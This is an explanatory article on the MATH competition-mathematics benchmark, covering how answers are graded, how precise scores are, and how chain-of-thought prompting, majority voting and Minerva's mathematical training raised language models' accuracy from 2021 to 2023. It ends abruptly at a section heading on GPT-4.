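# Chain-of-thought prompting and the MATH benchmark: how language models' mathematical accuracy rose, and where it is still unreliable

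## The MATH benchmark and its first results, 2021

MATH is a collection of 12,500 problems from US high-school mathematics competitions. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and the University of Chicago published it in 2021 as a benchmark, a fixed test for comparing language models. The best model they tried solved 6.9% of the test problems. By January 2026 the best models solved about 96% of a 500-problem sample of the same test. Some of that rise came from chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write intermediate steps (its chain of thought) before its final answer, either by showing it worked examples or by asking for the steps. In the researchers' 2021 tests, however, a model did slightly worse when it wrote out its solutions first than when it answered directly.

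A language model is a program that continues text. It handles text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words, digits or symbols. It computes a probability for each possible next token from the tokens so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Sampling means picking at random in proportion to those probabilities, so the same model can give different answers to the same question. The user's text is the prompt. A few-shot prompt begins with a few solved examples for the model to imitate. Fine-tuning instead continues the model's training on examples of the task, which changes its parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its predictions.

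### What MATH contains

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, drew their problems from contests such as the AMC 10 and AMC 12, which many American students take, and the harder AIME, which admits only students who did well on the AMC. They set aside 5,000 problems for testing and left 7,500 for training. Each problem comes with a full written solution as well as a final answer, so a model can learn from derivations as well as results. Much earlier work had used what Hendrycks and colleagues call plug-and-chug problems, such as dividing 1136975704 by −142121963 or solving 4 − 4 − 4 = 188m for m, and large models could already do most of those.

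The seven subjects are prealgebra, algebra, intermediate algebra, number theory, counting and probability, geometry, and precalculus. Arithmetic is not a separate subject. Prealgebra comes closest, and the other subjects test calculation only indirectly, because a calculation mistake can make an otherwise correct solution wrong. Each problem also has a difficulty level from 1 to 5, relative to its subject, so a level 5 prealgebra problem may be easier than a level 5 precalculus problem. As a rough guide, the first few questions of the AMC 8, a contest for younger students, are often level 1, and AIME questions are level 5.

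In one of the paper's examples, Tom has a red marble, a green one, a blue one and three identical yellow ones, and the solver must find how many different groups of two he can choose. Either both marbles are yellow, which gives one group, or they have different colours, which gives six, since there are six ways to pick two colours out of four. The answer is 1 + 6 = 7. The difficulty is in noticing that the yellow marbles are interchangeable, not in the arithmetic. A solver who treats all six marbles as distinct will count 15 pairs.

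Harder problems require a trick. In one, the task is to find the smallest value of √(58 − 42x) + √(149 − 140√(1 − x²)) for x between −1 and 1. School calculus gets messy here. But with x = cos θ, the law of cosines turns the first root into the third side of a triangle with sides 3 and 7 and angle θ between them, and the second into the third side of a triangle with sides 7 and 10 and angle 90° − θ. When the triangles are joined along the side of length 7, the two roots form a path between the far ends of two segments, of lengths 3 and 10, that meet at a right angle. The shortest such path is a straight line, so the minimum is √(9 + 100) = √109. The main difficulty is finding this geometric interpretation, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose competition mathematics because heuristics of this kind help to solve it.

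Geometry problems often need a figure, and the models of 2021 read only text. MATH therefore gives its diagrams as code in Asymptote, a drawing language in which a command such as draw((1,0)--(1,-2)) draws a line segment between those two points. A model can in principle work out the figure from the coordinates.

### Grading an answer

MATH's reference solutions put the final answer inside \boxed{}, a LaTeX command that draws a frame around it, and Hendrycks and colleagues trained their models to do the same so that a program could find the answer and check it. The program compares the boxed answer with the reference under rules that ignore spaces, make units optional, treat 0.5 and 1/2 as equal, and accept a polynomial's factors in any order. The resulting score, called final-answer accuracy, does not take the steps into account, so a correct answer at the end of a nonsensical solution earns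 full credit.

Later testers compare answers in other ways too, and the protocol of Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, has three of them side by side. Epoch AI uses only the 1,324 level 5 problems in the test set. Its prompt asks the model to solve the problem step by step and to put the answer on the last line, after the word "ANSWER" and a colon. A response without that line gets no points, however good the mathematics. Three scorers then compare the answer with the reference:

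- A string match compares the characters after some tidying, so that \frac1b and \frac{1}{b} count as equal.
- A symbolic check hands both expressions to SymPy, a computer algebra program, which can tell that 5/2 and 2.5 are the same number.
- A model grader asks a second language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, whether the two answers match. Epoch AI plots these scores by default.

The grading method can change a score more than improving the model would. In *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, answered each problem in the 500-problem sample eight times, and three graders marked the same 4,000 responses. The first looked for a line beginning "Answer:", which the prompt had requested, and gave a score of 18.6%. Qwen3 had mostly put its answers in a box instead, as it had been trained to do, and a second grader that also looked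 in the box gave 78.2%. The third replaced the string match with a symbolic check, which accepted equivalent answers such as 2√2 for √8, and gave 96.4%.

Rankings have shifted for the same reason. The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used to require the exact sentence "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company regraded all 3,751 models on the level 5 problems with a better parser, and the average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 percentage points. Scores for models from the Chinese company DeepSeek almost tripled because the old grader could not parse boxed answers.

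A more lenient grader is not always more accurate. The new parser accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which a strict examiner would not. A symbolic check also treats x² − 2x + 1 as equal to (x − 1)², so a model asked to factor x² − 2x + 1 could get credit for copying the expression from the question. However, the large errors on record come from graders marking correct answers wrong. Such errors probably affected the 2021 scores less than later ones, because most of the models tested in 2021 had trained on MATH's own solutions and learned its format.

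### How precise a score is

Even with perfect grading, a score depends on which problems are in the test. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's problems as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool and estimates how far the score may be from the model's accuracy on the whole pool. If a model gets a fraction s of n problems right, the standard error is √(s(1 − s)/n), and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. For a model that scores 95%, that is about 1.9 percentage points either way on 500 problems and 0.6 on the full 5,000.

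That matters for almost every recent result, because since 2024 most testers have used the 500-problem sample, known as MATH-500. If two laboratories separately report 94% and 96% on it, the 2-point gap has an uncertainty of about 2.7 points, so those figures alone cannot show which model is better.

Testers can compare two models more precisely if they have both models' answers to the same problems. Models tend to agree on which problems are hard, so comparing them problem by problem removes the variation they share from the choice of problems. Miller gives the example of two invented models that score 65.5% and 63.0% on all 5,000 problems, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The interval for the 2.5-point lead runs from 1.2 to 3.8 points, so the lead is probably real. With only 500 problems, the interval would run from about −1.7 to 6.7 points, and there might be no real lead.

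Sampling also adds noise, since a model may solve a problem on one attempt and miss it on the next. Averaging several attempts per problem reduces this noise. Miller calculates that if difficulty is spread evenly across the problems, two attempts cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half. In that case, no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of problems. These formulas don't account for mistakes in the test itself, and some of MATH's reference answers are wrong.

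### The first scores

Hendrycks and colleagues tested two families of models from OpenAI: GPT-2, whose largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, and GPT-3, whose largest has 175 billion. They trained GPT-2 first on AMPS, a 23-gigabyte training set they had built from about 100,000 Khan Academy exercises and some 5 million problems generated by computer algebra scripts, and then on MATH's own training problems. OpenAI's interface did not allow that much extra training for GPT-3. The team could fine-tune the 13-billion-parameter version on MATH, but could only use few-shot prompting with the largest. Their prompt contained eight problems with final answers but no solutions, for lack of space.

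| Model | Parameters | Preparation | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.1 billion | AMPS, then MATH | 5.4% |
| GPT-2 | 0.3 billion | AMPS, then MATH | 6.2% |
| GPT-2 | 0.7 billion | AMPS, then MATH | 6.4% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5 billion | AMPS, then MATH | 6.9% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 3.0% |
| GPT-3 | 13 billion | fine-tuned on MATH | 5.6% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | eight examples in the prompt | 5.2% |

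The largest model in the table did no better than the smallest, which had less than a thousandth of its parameters. This is partly because the models were trained differently, but it does show that the right training data mattered more than size in this range. The authors estimated that AMPS helped about as much as a 130-fold increase in parameters. Accuracy fell as problems got harder, with the best GPT-2 model solving around 15% of level 1 problems and 4% of level 5.

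GPT-2's confidence was also a poor guide to which of its answers were correct. It often gave its answers probabilities near 100%, whether they were right or wrong. For a random pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the correct one had the higher confidence 68.8% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

For comparison, the team gave 20 of the test problems to six people, who had an hour and no calculator. A student who did not like mathematics got 8 right, one who was indifferent to it got 13, and two who liked it got 14 and 15. A former contestant with a perfect AMC 10 score got 18, as did a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, whose only errors were small arithmetic slips. These results are the source of the human range of 40% to 90% on MATH. The range is very rough because all six were university students of computer science, four of them had co-written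 the paper, and a score of 8 out of 20 has a confidence interval of about 21 percentage points either way. The limit of three minutes a problem also made it partly a test of speed, and the paper puts expert performance, given enough time, at 100% in theory.

### Writing the solution first

People rarely solve competition problems in their heads, and Hendrycks and colleagues saw a reason to let models write out their work too. A model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so if it must answer immediately, a hard problem gets hardly more computation than an easy one. If it can write out a solution first, it can use each step as input to the next, and it does more computation on problems that need longer solutions.

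The test was simple to run because the researchers had fine-tuned GPT-2 to give either the answer alone or a full solution, depending on the label at the end of the prompt. In half of the training examples, the problem was followed by "Final Answer:" and the answer, and in the other half by "Full Solution:" and the worked solution, ending in the boxed answer. The 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 6.9% with the "Final Answer:" label and 5.3% with the "Full Solution:" label.

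The drop is small but probably real. On 5,000 problems, a difference of 1.6 points has a margin of error of about 0.9 points either way, even without a problem-by-problem comparison. The two runs differed in one technical setting, the number of candidates the program tracked at once while searching for the most likely output. It tracked 20 for direct answers and 10 for full solutions, which may account for a little of the gap.

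Hendrycks and colleagues suggested that errors snowball, because a mistake in an early step becomes part of the text the model continues from, and later steps build on it. They ran no experiment to isolate this hypothesised effect, but the solutions they printed are fairly consistent with it. In one problem, a right triangle with legs of 8 and 15 centimetres turns about one of its legs, and the task is to find the largest volume it can sweep out, which is 600π. GPT-2 wrote a fraction unrelated to volume, simplified it to 120/7, wrote that this equalled 120π and boxed the result. On another problem it reached the correct answer, 8, through a string of false inequalities. But its reasoning was correct on a problem that asked how many three-digit numbers of the form ab5 are divisible by 3. It wrote that the two-digit number ab must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, and that 30 of the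 90 two-digit numbers do. This solution is neater than the reference solution, which goes through the digit sums case by case.

The team tested whether correct steps would help the 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 by giving it the first part of the reference solution as a hint and asking for the final answer. They varied the hint from nothing to the entire solution except the answer, and retrained the model for each length. Accuracy rose with longer hints, but even with the longest the model got only about 40% right. Some reference solutions leave a last calculation to the reader, but the result still suggests that GPT-2 often could not read off the conclusion of a correct argument, a second weakness that snowballing does not explain. A model like that has little to gain from its own steps, even when they are correct.

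Worked solutions seemed more useful as training material. When the team fine-tuned the largest GPT-2 on final answers alone, its score fell from 6.9% to 6.3%, which the team counted as a 10% relative benefit from the solutions. This is weak evidence, because a gap of 0.6 points is within the margin of error for two separate scores on 5,000 problems.

So the finding that written steps do not help rested on one model of 1.5 billion parameters. The team did not test whether steps helped GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. They gave it a prompt that showed answers without solutions and capped its output at 20 tokens.

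### Predictions from 2021

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* also estimates how large a model would have to be to reach 40%, the score of the human participant least enthusiastic about mathematics. Assuming a log-linear trend, in which each tenfold increase in parameters adds the same number of points, the estimate is about 10^35 parameters. The scores of the smallest and largest GPT-2 models are enough to reproduce this figure. A 15-fold increase in size raised accuracy from 5.4% to 6.9%, or about 1.3 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, gaining the remaining 33 points would take 26 more tenfold increases from the largest model's 1.5 × 10^9 parameters.

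This forecast is extremely fragile. It extends a line fitted over little more than one order of magnitude across 26 orders of magnitude, and the sampling error in the two scores alone would allow anything from roughly 10^25 parameters to beyond 10^75. Every number in that range is far too large to be practical, so the noise does not undermine the paper's conclusion that, if the trend continued, bigger versions of the same models would not solve MATH and the field would need new algorithms. Clark reported the result in *Import AI 240*, a newsletter on AI research, under the heading "The unbeatable MATH benchmark" and welcomed a test that was "a long, long way" from being solved.

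In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the paper's authors, asked forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind to estimate future best scores on MATH, with prize money for accuracy. Their central estimates were 12.7% in June 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 estimate surprisingly high. But on 30 June 2022 Google published a score of 50.3%, far above the first estimate, and Steinhardt (2022), in *Has Progress on Math been Surprising?*, told a workshop that progress had been much faster than the forecasts. The later estimates were also too low. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, had asked users of Metaculus, another forecasting site, how high the score would go before 2025, and the question resolved at 94.8%.

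## Chain-of-thought prompting and the rise to 50%, 2022

In June 2022, Google reported that Minerva, a language model with 540 billion parameters, scored 50.3% on MATH. Minerva wrote out its solutions before answering, which had lowered GPT-2's score a year earlier. In between, researchers had found prompts that got large models to write useful steps, and a way to combine many attempts at the same problem. Google combined these methods with training on a large amount of mathematical text.

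### Written steps before 2022

Two papers from late 2021 had already found tasks on which writing out steps helped. In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) trained models to write intermediate results in a "scratchpad". To add 29 and 57, the model first writes that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 plus the carry gives 8, and then the sum, 86. The models had up to a billion parameters and trained on numbers of up to eight digits. The larger models learned to add with a scratchpad and got some nine- and ten-digit sums right, but even the largest failed to learn the task without one.

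The gain from using a scratchpad depended on how well a model had learned the format. Nye and colleagues trained a 137-billion-parameter model on only 374 programming tasks, then asked it to predict the output of real Python programs. It got 5% right with a scratchpad and 10% without one.

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, tested whether written steps help models solve word problems. Their benchmark, GSM8K, has about 8,500 grade-school problems, 1,000 of them for testing, which take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, who get 6 each. A GPT-3 model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the problems after fine-tuning on worked solutions, but only 5.2% after fine-tuning on final answers alone. Written steps therefore already helped in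 2021, on problems much easier than MATH's. Part of the gap may be due to a calculator, which filled in the result whenever a model wrote a calculation in a special format. A model that gave only the answer wrote no calculations, so it did not use the calculator.

Cobbe and colleagues mainly proposed using a verifier, a second model that estimates how likely a solution is to be correct. They had a fine-tuned model generate 100 solutions to each training problem, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained the verifier on the results. For each test problem, the first model again generated 100 solutions, and the one with the highest verifier score became the answer. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outscored a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. The largest model with a verifier reached 55%, the record on GSM8K at the start of 2022. Generating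 more than 400 solutions per problem made the results worse, probably because it produced more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly.

### The chain-of-thought prompt

Fine-tuning on GSM8K took 7,500 worked solutions. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used eight, and left the model's parameters alone. To the questions and answers of a standard few-shot prompt, their chain-of-thought prompt adds the working, and the model imitates the pattern. Slightly condensed, the paper's opening example compares the two like this:

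| | Standard prompt | Chain-of-thought prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Example question | Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. How many has he now? | The same |
| Example answer | The answer is 11. | Roger had 5. Two cans of 3 make 6 more. 5 + 6 = 11. The answer is 11. |
| New question | A cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. How many are there? | The same |
| Model's output | The answer is 27. | It had 23 and used 20, so 23 − 20 = 3. It bought 6, so 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9. |

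Wei and colleagues wrote the eight examples by hand, without tuning the wording, and used the same eight for four of their five sets of word problems. They tested several families of models, including GPT-3 and two of Google's, LaMDA and PaLM. These are some of the scores on GSM8K (the sizes for GPT-3 are presumed, since OpenAI had not confirmed them):

| Model | Parameters | Direct answer | Chain of thought |
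|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 0.35 billion | 2.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0% | 2.4% |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6% | 46.9% |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5% | 14.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9% | 4.1% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6% | 29.9% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9% | 56.9% |

PaLM's 56.9% was a new record, though its lead over the 55% from GPT-3 with a verifier is within the margin of error on a test of this size. More importantly, PaLM used eight examples instead of thousands.

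Small models did worse with the longer prompt. Their chains of thought were fluent but illogical, and some repeated themselves and never reached an answer. Wei and colleagues write that the method starts to help at around 100 billion parameters, but in their own table the score of the 62-billion-parameter PaLM tripled. Whether the method helps evidently depends on the model as well as its size.

Chain-of-thought prompting improved accuracy most on problems with more steps. On a set of one-step problems, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with both standard and chain-of-thought prompts. On MultiArith, whose problems take several steps, chain-of-thought prompting raised its score from 42.2% to 94.7%.

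The team also read 50 solutions in which LaMDA 137B reached the right answer, and found the reasoning sound in all but one or two (the paper gives both counts). One of the exceptions was a problem that asks how many of 36 penguins stay behind when a third go swimming and another third go to eat. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins and gave 12 as the answer, which is correct, but it never subtracted the two groups from the total. Of 50 solutions with wrong answers, 46% needed only a small repair, such as correcting a calculation or adding a missing step, and the other 54% had serious errors of understanding or coherence.

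### Which part of the prompt matters

A chain of thought differs from a direct answer in several ways at once. It contains an equation, it is longer, and it may bring relevant knowledge to the surface. Wei and colleagues tested each of these explanations with an altered prompt. With LaMDA 137B, for which direct answers scored 6.5% on GSM8K and full chains 14.3%, the results were:

- **Equation only.** The examples showed an equation before the answer and no words. The score was 5.4%.
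- **Extra tokens only.** The examples showed a row of dots, as many as the equation had characters. The score was 6.4%.
- **Steps after the answer.** The examples gave the answer first and the reasoning second. The score was 6.1%.

None of the three did better than a direct answer, and PaLM 540B showed a similar pattern. For these models, the steps helped only if they came before the answer and had content. The test with dots is the least conclusive, since a model that wasn't trained to use dots might be unable to benefit from the extra computation even if it needs more.

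Equations alone did help on easier problems. On MAWPS, a collection of mostly one- and two-step problems, they raised LaMDA's score from 43.2% to 50.1%, about half the gain from full chains of thought. GSM8K problems are harder to translate directly into an equation. In one, Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong session and 25% more in the next 20, and the task is to find his total. When prompted for an equation, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking 25% of the minutes instead of the points. It also got the arithmetic wrong, since the expression equals 9, which is coincidentally the correct answer. With a full chain of thought, it calculated that 25% more than 4 is 5, and that 4 + 5 = 9.

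Including reasoning steps in the examples mattered more than how the steps were worded. When two other members of the team wrote their own reasoning for the same eight questions, LaMDA scored 15.5% and 17.6%. A deliberately terse version gave 11.1%, and examples from GSM8K's training set gave about 12.6%.

### Asking for steps without examples

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) showed in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* that even the eight examples were optional. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question and let the model continue. They then gave the model the question and its reasoning, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is", and the model filled in the number. This is called zero-shot prompting because the prompt has no solved examples.

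With text-davinci-002, the largest GPT-3 model in Wei and colleagues' table, the added sentence raised accuracy on GSM8K from 10.4% to 40.7%. Prompting the same model with eight examples gave 15.6% when the examples had direct answers and 48.7% when they had worked steps. The added sentence raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 12.5% to 43.0%. Small models again gained little or nothing, as did large models on problems that need only one step.

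Kojima and colleagues tried 16 different phrases on MultiArith. Some of the results, again with text-davinci-002, were:

| Words after the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| No added phrase | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |

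A phrase helped if it led naturally into a worked solution, and the single word "First," was nearly as effective as "Let's think step by step." This suggests that large models had already learned to write step-by-step solutions from their training text, and that the prompt only had to make such a solution likely. Unsuitable examples could be worse than none. When the prompt contained worked examples from a multiple-choice test of common sense, accuracy on MultiArith was 27.0%, far below what "Let's think step by step" achieved without examples.

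Because the method gave the model no examples to show where a solution should stop, the model sometimes continued past the right answer and changed it to a wrong one.

### Majority voting

All these scores came from a single solution per problem, for which the model took the most probable token at every point. If the model samples its tokens instead, it writes a different solution each time. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, made use of that variety. Their method, self-consistency, is also known as majority voting and works as follows:

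1. Give the model the problem with a chain-of-thought prompt.
2. Sample many solutions independently. Wang and colleagues took 40.
3. Read the final answer of each solution, ignore the steps, and return the answer that occurs most often.

In symbols, if m solutions end in the answers a₁, …, aₘ, the method returns the answer a that maximises Σᵢ 1(aᵢ = a), where 1(aᵢ = a) is 1 if solution i ends in a and 0 otherwise. On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 56.5% to 74.4%. It required no verifier or further training, but the model had to generate 40 times as much text.

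In majority voting, the right answer only has to be more common than any other answer. Suppose a model reaches the right answer to a problem 40% of the time and no single wrong answer more than 15% of the time. Of 40 solutions, about 16 will end in the right answer and at most about 6 in any particular wrong one. The counts vary by chance, so the right answer won't always win, but voting would still raise accuracy on this problem from 40% to about 95%, even if four wrong answers split the other 60% equally.

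Suppose the model still reaches the right answer 40% of the time, but a common mistake leads it to the same wrong answer 45% of the time. Among 40 solutions, the wrong answer appears 18 times on average and the right one 16 times, and the right answer wins the vote only about 37% of the time. Sampling more solutions lowers that figure further, to about 4% with 1,000 solutions.

Voting therefore works on problems where the correct answer comes up more often than any single wrong answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar example, in which voting succeeds although the right answer comes up only 30% of the time, because the wrong answers differ from one another. It also states that accuracy always improves with more solutions. That can hold for the average over a benchmark, but it is false for any problem where a wrong answer is the most common one.

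Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each solution by the probability the model gave it. With probabilities adjusted for length, this made almost no difference (74.1%), because the model gave nearly the same probability to all its solutions, right or wrong. PaLM's confidence was about as unhelpful as GPT-2's had been on MATH. Agreement between solutions was a better sign of a correct answer than the probability of any one of them.

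### Minerva

None of these three prompting papers used MATH. In *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (2022) applied the methods to it with the Minerva models. They took the finished PaLM models, with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, and trained them further on a collection of 38.5 billion tokens of mathematical text, mixed with a little ordinary text. About 21 billion tokens came from scientific preprints and 17.5 billion from web pages that contain formulas. The team kept those formulas as LaTeX code when it removed the pages' other formatting, so the models saw whole equations together with the sentences that explain them. The largest model trained on only 26 billion tokens, less than one pass through the collection, and might have improved with more.

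The prompt for MATH contained four problems from the benchmark's training set with full solutions. They asked for the domain of an expression with a square root, the determinant of a product of two matrices, the number of times a man must lift lighter weights to lift the same total weight, and the ratio of two constants in a pair of equations. Each solution ended with the same wording, which gave the final answer and expressed the hope that it was correct. The Open LLM Leaderboard later required nearly the same wording. The models had no calculator. For the main results, the team did not train the models on MATH's training problems, and when it checked whether they had memorised test problems, it found little evidence that they had.

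| Parameters | PaLM | Minerva, one solution | Minerva, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5% | 14.1% | 25.4% |
| 62 billion | 4.4% | 27.6% | 43.4% |
| 540 billion | 8.8% | 33.6% | 50.3% |

For the vote, the two smaller models generated 256 solutions to each problem and the largest generated 64. Under the same conditions, OpenAI's davinci-002 scored 19.1% with a single solution per problem.

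### Prompt, training and voting compared

PaLM's prompt very probably contained the same four worked solutions as Minerva's, which helps in separating the causes of this rise. The paper never states this outright, but it describes only one few-shot prompt for MATH. Its comparison of training methods also lists 1.5% for the smallest PaLM model and 14.1% for the smallest Minerva model under the same label, "Few Shot".

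If so, PaLM, a very large general model, scored 8.8% on MATH with a chain-of-thought prompt and no special training. That is only 1.9 points above the best score of GPT-2, a model 360 times smaller that, unlike PaLM, had been trained on MATH. Mathematical training then added 24.8 points, and voting added another 16.7.

On GSM8K, by contrast, the chain-of-thought prompt added 39 points to PaLM 540B's score, while mathematical training added only about 2, taking it from 56.5% to 58.8%. Voting raised that to 78.5%. Mathematical training probably added so little because grade-school problems need little knowledge beyond arithmetic and everyday situations, which PaLM had already learned, so getting it to work in steps was enough. MATH also requires facts and techniques, such as trigonometric identities or modular arithmetic, that a prompt with four examples cannot teach.

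However, these figures do not show how much the prompt contributed to Minerva's success, because Lewkowycz and colleagues report no direct-answer score on MATH for Minerva or PaLM. Written steps may well have helped Minerva more than PaLM, because much of what Minerva learned from its training text was how to carry out derivations, and a model that must answer at once cannot write one out.

The evidence that the training text improved accuracy is stronger. The 8-billion-parameter Minerva outscored a PaLM more than sixty times its size, 14.1% to 8.8%. Training on a broad collection of mathematics also helped more than training on MATH's own training problems. Fine-tuning the smallest PaLM on those problems raised its score from 1.5% to at most 5.6%, while fine-tuning the smallest Minerva on them lowered its score slightly, from 14.1% to about 13%. OpenAI's score of 19.1% shows that Minerva's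 training method was not the only way to beat PaLM. The company had not published what its model was trained on, so the cause of its higher score is unknown.

Voting with 64 solutions per problem already achieved 97% of the accuracy it would reach with a very large number. Lewkowycz and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that 64 solutions can reliably separate the two leading answers only when their shares differ by about 25 percentage points or more. More solutions can separate answers whose shares are closer, but they cannot help when the model's most likely answer is wrong.

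Such problems were common. For 84.5% of the problems, at least one of the 62-billion-parameter model's 256 solutions ended in the right answer, but voting selected the right answer for only 43.4%. On about two problems in five, the model produced the right answer at least once but voting selected a different one. Some of those right answers were flukes, but after allowing for them, the team estimated that the model had properly solved at least 65% of the problems at least once. A better way of choosing among its solutions could therefore have raised the score considerably. Choosing the solution to which the model assigned the highest probability was less accurate than voting, scoring 23.8% against 42.0% under slightly stricter grading.

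### Mistakes, and right answers from wrong reasoning

To see what kinds of mistakes a larger model avoids, Lewkowycz and colleagues compared the two smaller versions of Minerva. They found 201 problems on which the 62-billion-parameter version won its vote and the 8-billion-parameter version did not, and sorted the smaller model's mistakes:

| Mistake | Problems |
|---|---|
| Incorrect reasoning | 82 |
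| Incorrect calculation | 70 |
| Misunderstood question | 22 |
| Incorrect fact | 16 |
| Solution too short | 4 |
| Invented mathematical object | 4 |
| Other | 3 |

One example of incorrect reasoning comes from a problem in which Jenny doubles her number of free throws at each practice and makes 48 at the fifth. Asked how many she made at the first, the model halved 48 once and answered 24 instead of 3. In another problem, √400 = √81 + √n, the model dropped the square roots and got n = 319 instead of 121. The paper counts this as a calculation error, though it could as easily count as a false rule of algebra, so the line between the two largest categories is not sharp. The counts also leave out every problem that both models failed, so they cover only mistakes that the larger model had learned to avoid. Those were probably easier to avoid than the ones it still made.

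The automatic grader ignores the steps, so the team also checked by hand what share of correct answers had wrong or incomplete reasoning. They used the 62-billion-parameter model's solutions to 100 random problems, 20 from each difficulty level. The share was 8% overall, below 5% at levels 1 and 3, 10% at level 2, 15% at level 4 and 30% at level 5. The 30% is based on no more than 20 answers, so its margin of error is at least 20 points either way, but a rise with difficulty makes sense, since a model that can solve few hard problems properly will get a larger share of its right answers by luck. If the 8% is accurate, about 25 points of the model's 27.6% on MATH come from sound solutions.

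Minerva's correct answers owed the most to luck when they appeared only once among its 256 solutions. One problem was to count the integers from 25 to 250 that are not perfect cubes. Four of the 226 integers are cubes (27, 64, 125 and 216), so the answer is 222. Minerva instead cubed 25 and 250, took the logarithms of the results, rounded them down to 4 and 7, and concluded from 7 − 4 + 1 = 4 that there were four cubes. It then subtracted 4 from 226 to get 222.

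The team read 25 of these one-off answers and judged the reasoning wrong in 40% of them, but the true share may be higher. Another problem asks for sin(arcsin 0.4 + arcsin 0.5) · sin(arcsin 0.5 − arcsin 0.4), and the model replaced the two factors with 0.9 and 0.1, as if arcsines could be added by adding the numbers inside them. The true factors are about 0.805 and 0.112, but their product is still exactly 0.09, because sin(x + y) · sin(x − y) always equals sin²x − sin²y. The paper classifies this solution as a correct answer with unexplained steps, although the step is false.

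### Why steps helped in 2022 and not in 2021

A written solution replaces one hard prediction with several easier ones, but an error in any of them can make the answer wrong. Suppose a problem takes eight steps and a model gets each one right 70% of the time, independently of the others. Its solution will be right about 6% of the time, no more often than GPT-2's direct answers on MATH. At 87% per step, it will be right 33% of the time. Real solutions don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the calculation shows how a moderate improvement in each step could turn written steps from a slight handicap into a large advantage.

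Larger models made fewer errors per step. Wei and colleagues read 45 wrong solutions by PaLM 62B and found that PaLM 540B avoided a large share of each kind of error. One problem was to find how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from a 4-foot wire. The smaller model multiplied 4 by 6, while the larger one converted the length to 48 inches and divided by 6.

Size was only part of the explanation, though. GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters did worse on GSM8K when its prompt had eight worked examples, yet the 6-billion-parameter version that Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of worked solutions did four times as well with steps as without. A fairly small model could evidently use written steps if it had enough examples to learn from and the problems were easy. GPT-2 also had thousands of worked solutions when Hendrycks and colleagues tested it, but it was smaller still and MATH is much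 harder. Even PaLM, with 540 billion parameters and a good prompt, scored only 8.8% on MATH, and the steps became reliable enough only with mathematical training.

In 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues tested the same model on MATH with and without written solutions, but the Minerva paper does not include such a test. That steps had begun to help on MATH can therefore only be inferred from the controlled comparisons on GSM8K and from Minerva's score with a single written solution, which was nearly five times as high as the best direct-answer score of 2021.

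## GPT-4, code and the checking of steps, 2023

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. With one chain of thought per problem it solved about half of MATH, a level Minerva had reached only by voting over 64 solutions. By August, a version of GPT-4 that could run Python programs had reached 84.3%, helped by a prompt that told it to check its answers and by a vote over 16 solutions. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, reported that result along with a series of lower scores for GPT-4:

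| Method | Solutions per problem | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, baseline | 1 | 42.2% |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 1 | 50.4% |
| GPT-4, progressive hints | 2.8 on average | 53.9% |
| GPT-4 with a code interpreter | 1 | 69.7% |
| The same, told to verify its answer in words | 1 | 69.3% |
| The same, told to verify its answer in code | 1 | 73.5% |
| Verification in code and weighted voting | 16 | 84.3% |

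### Longer examples and hints

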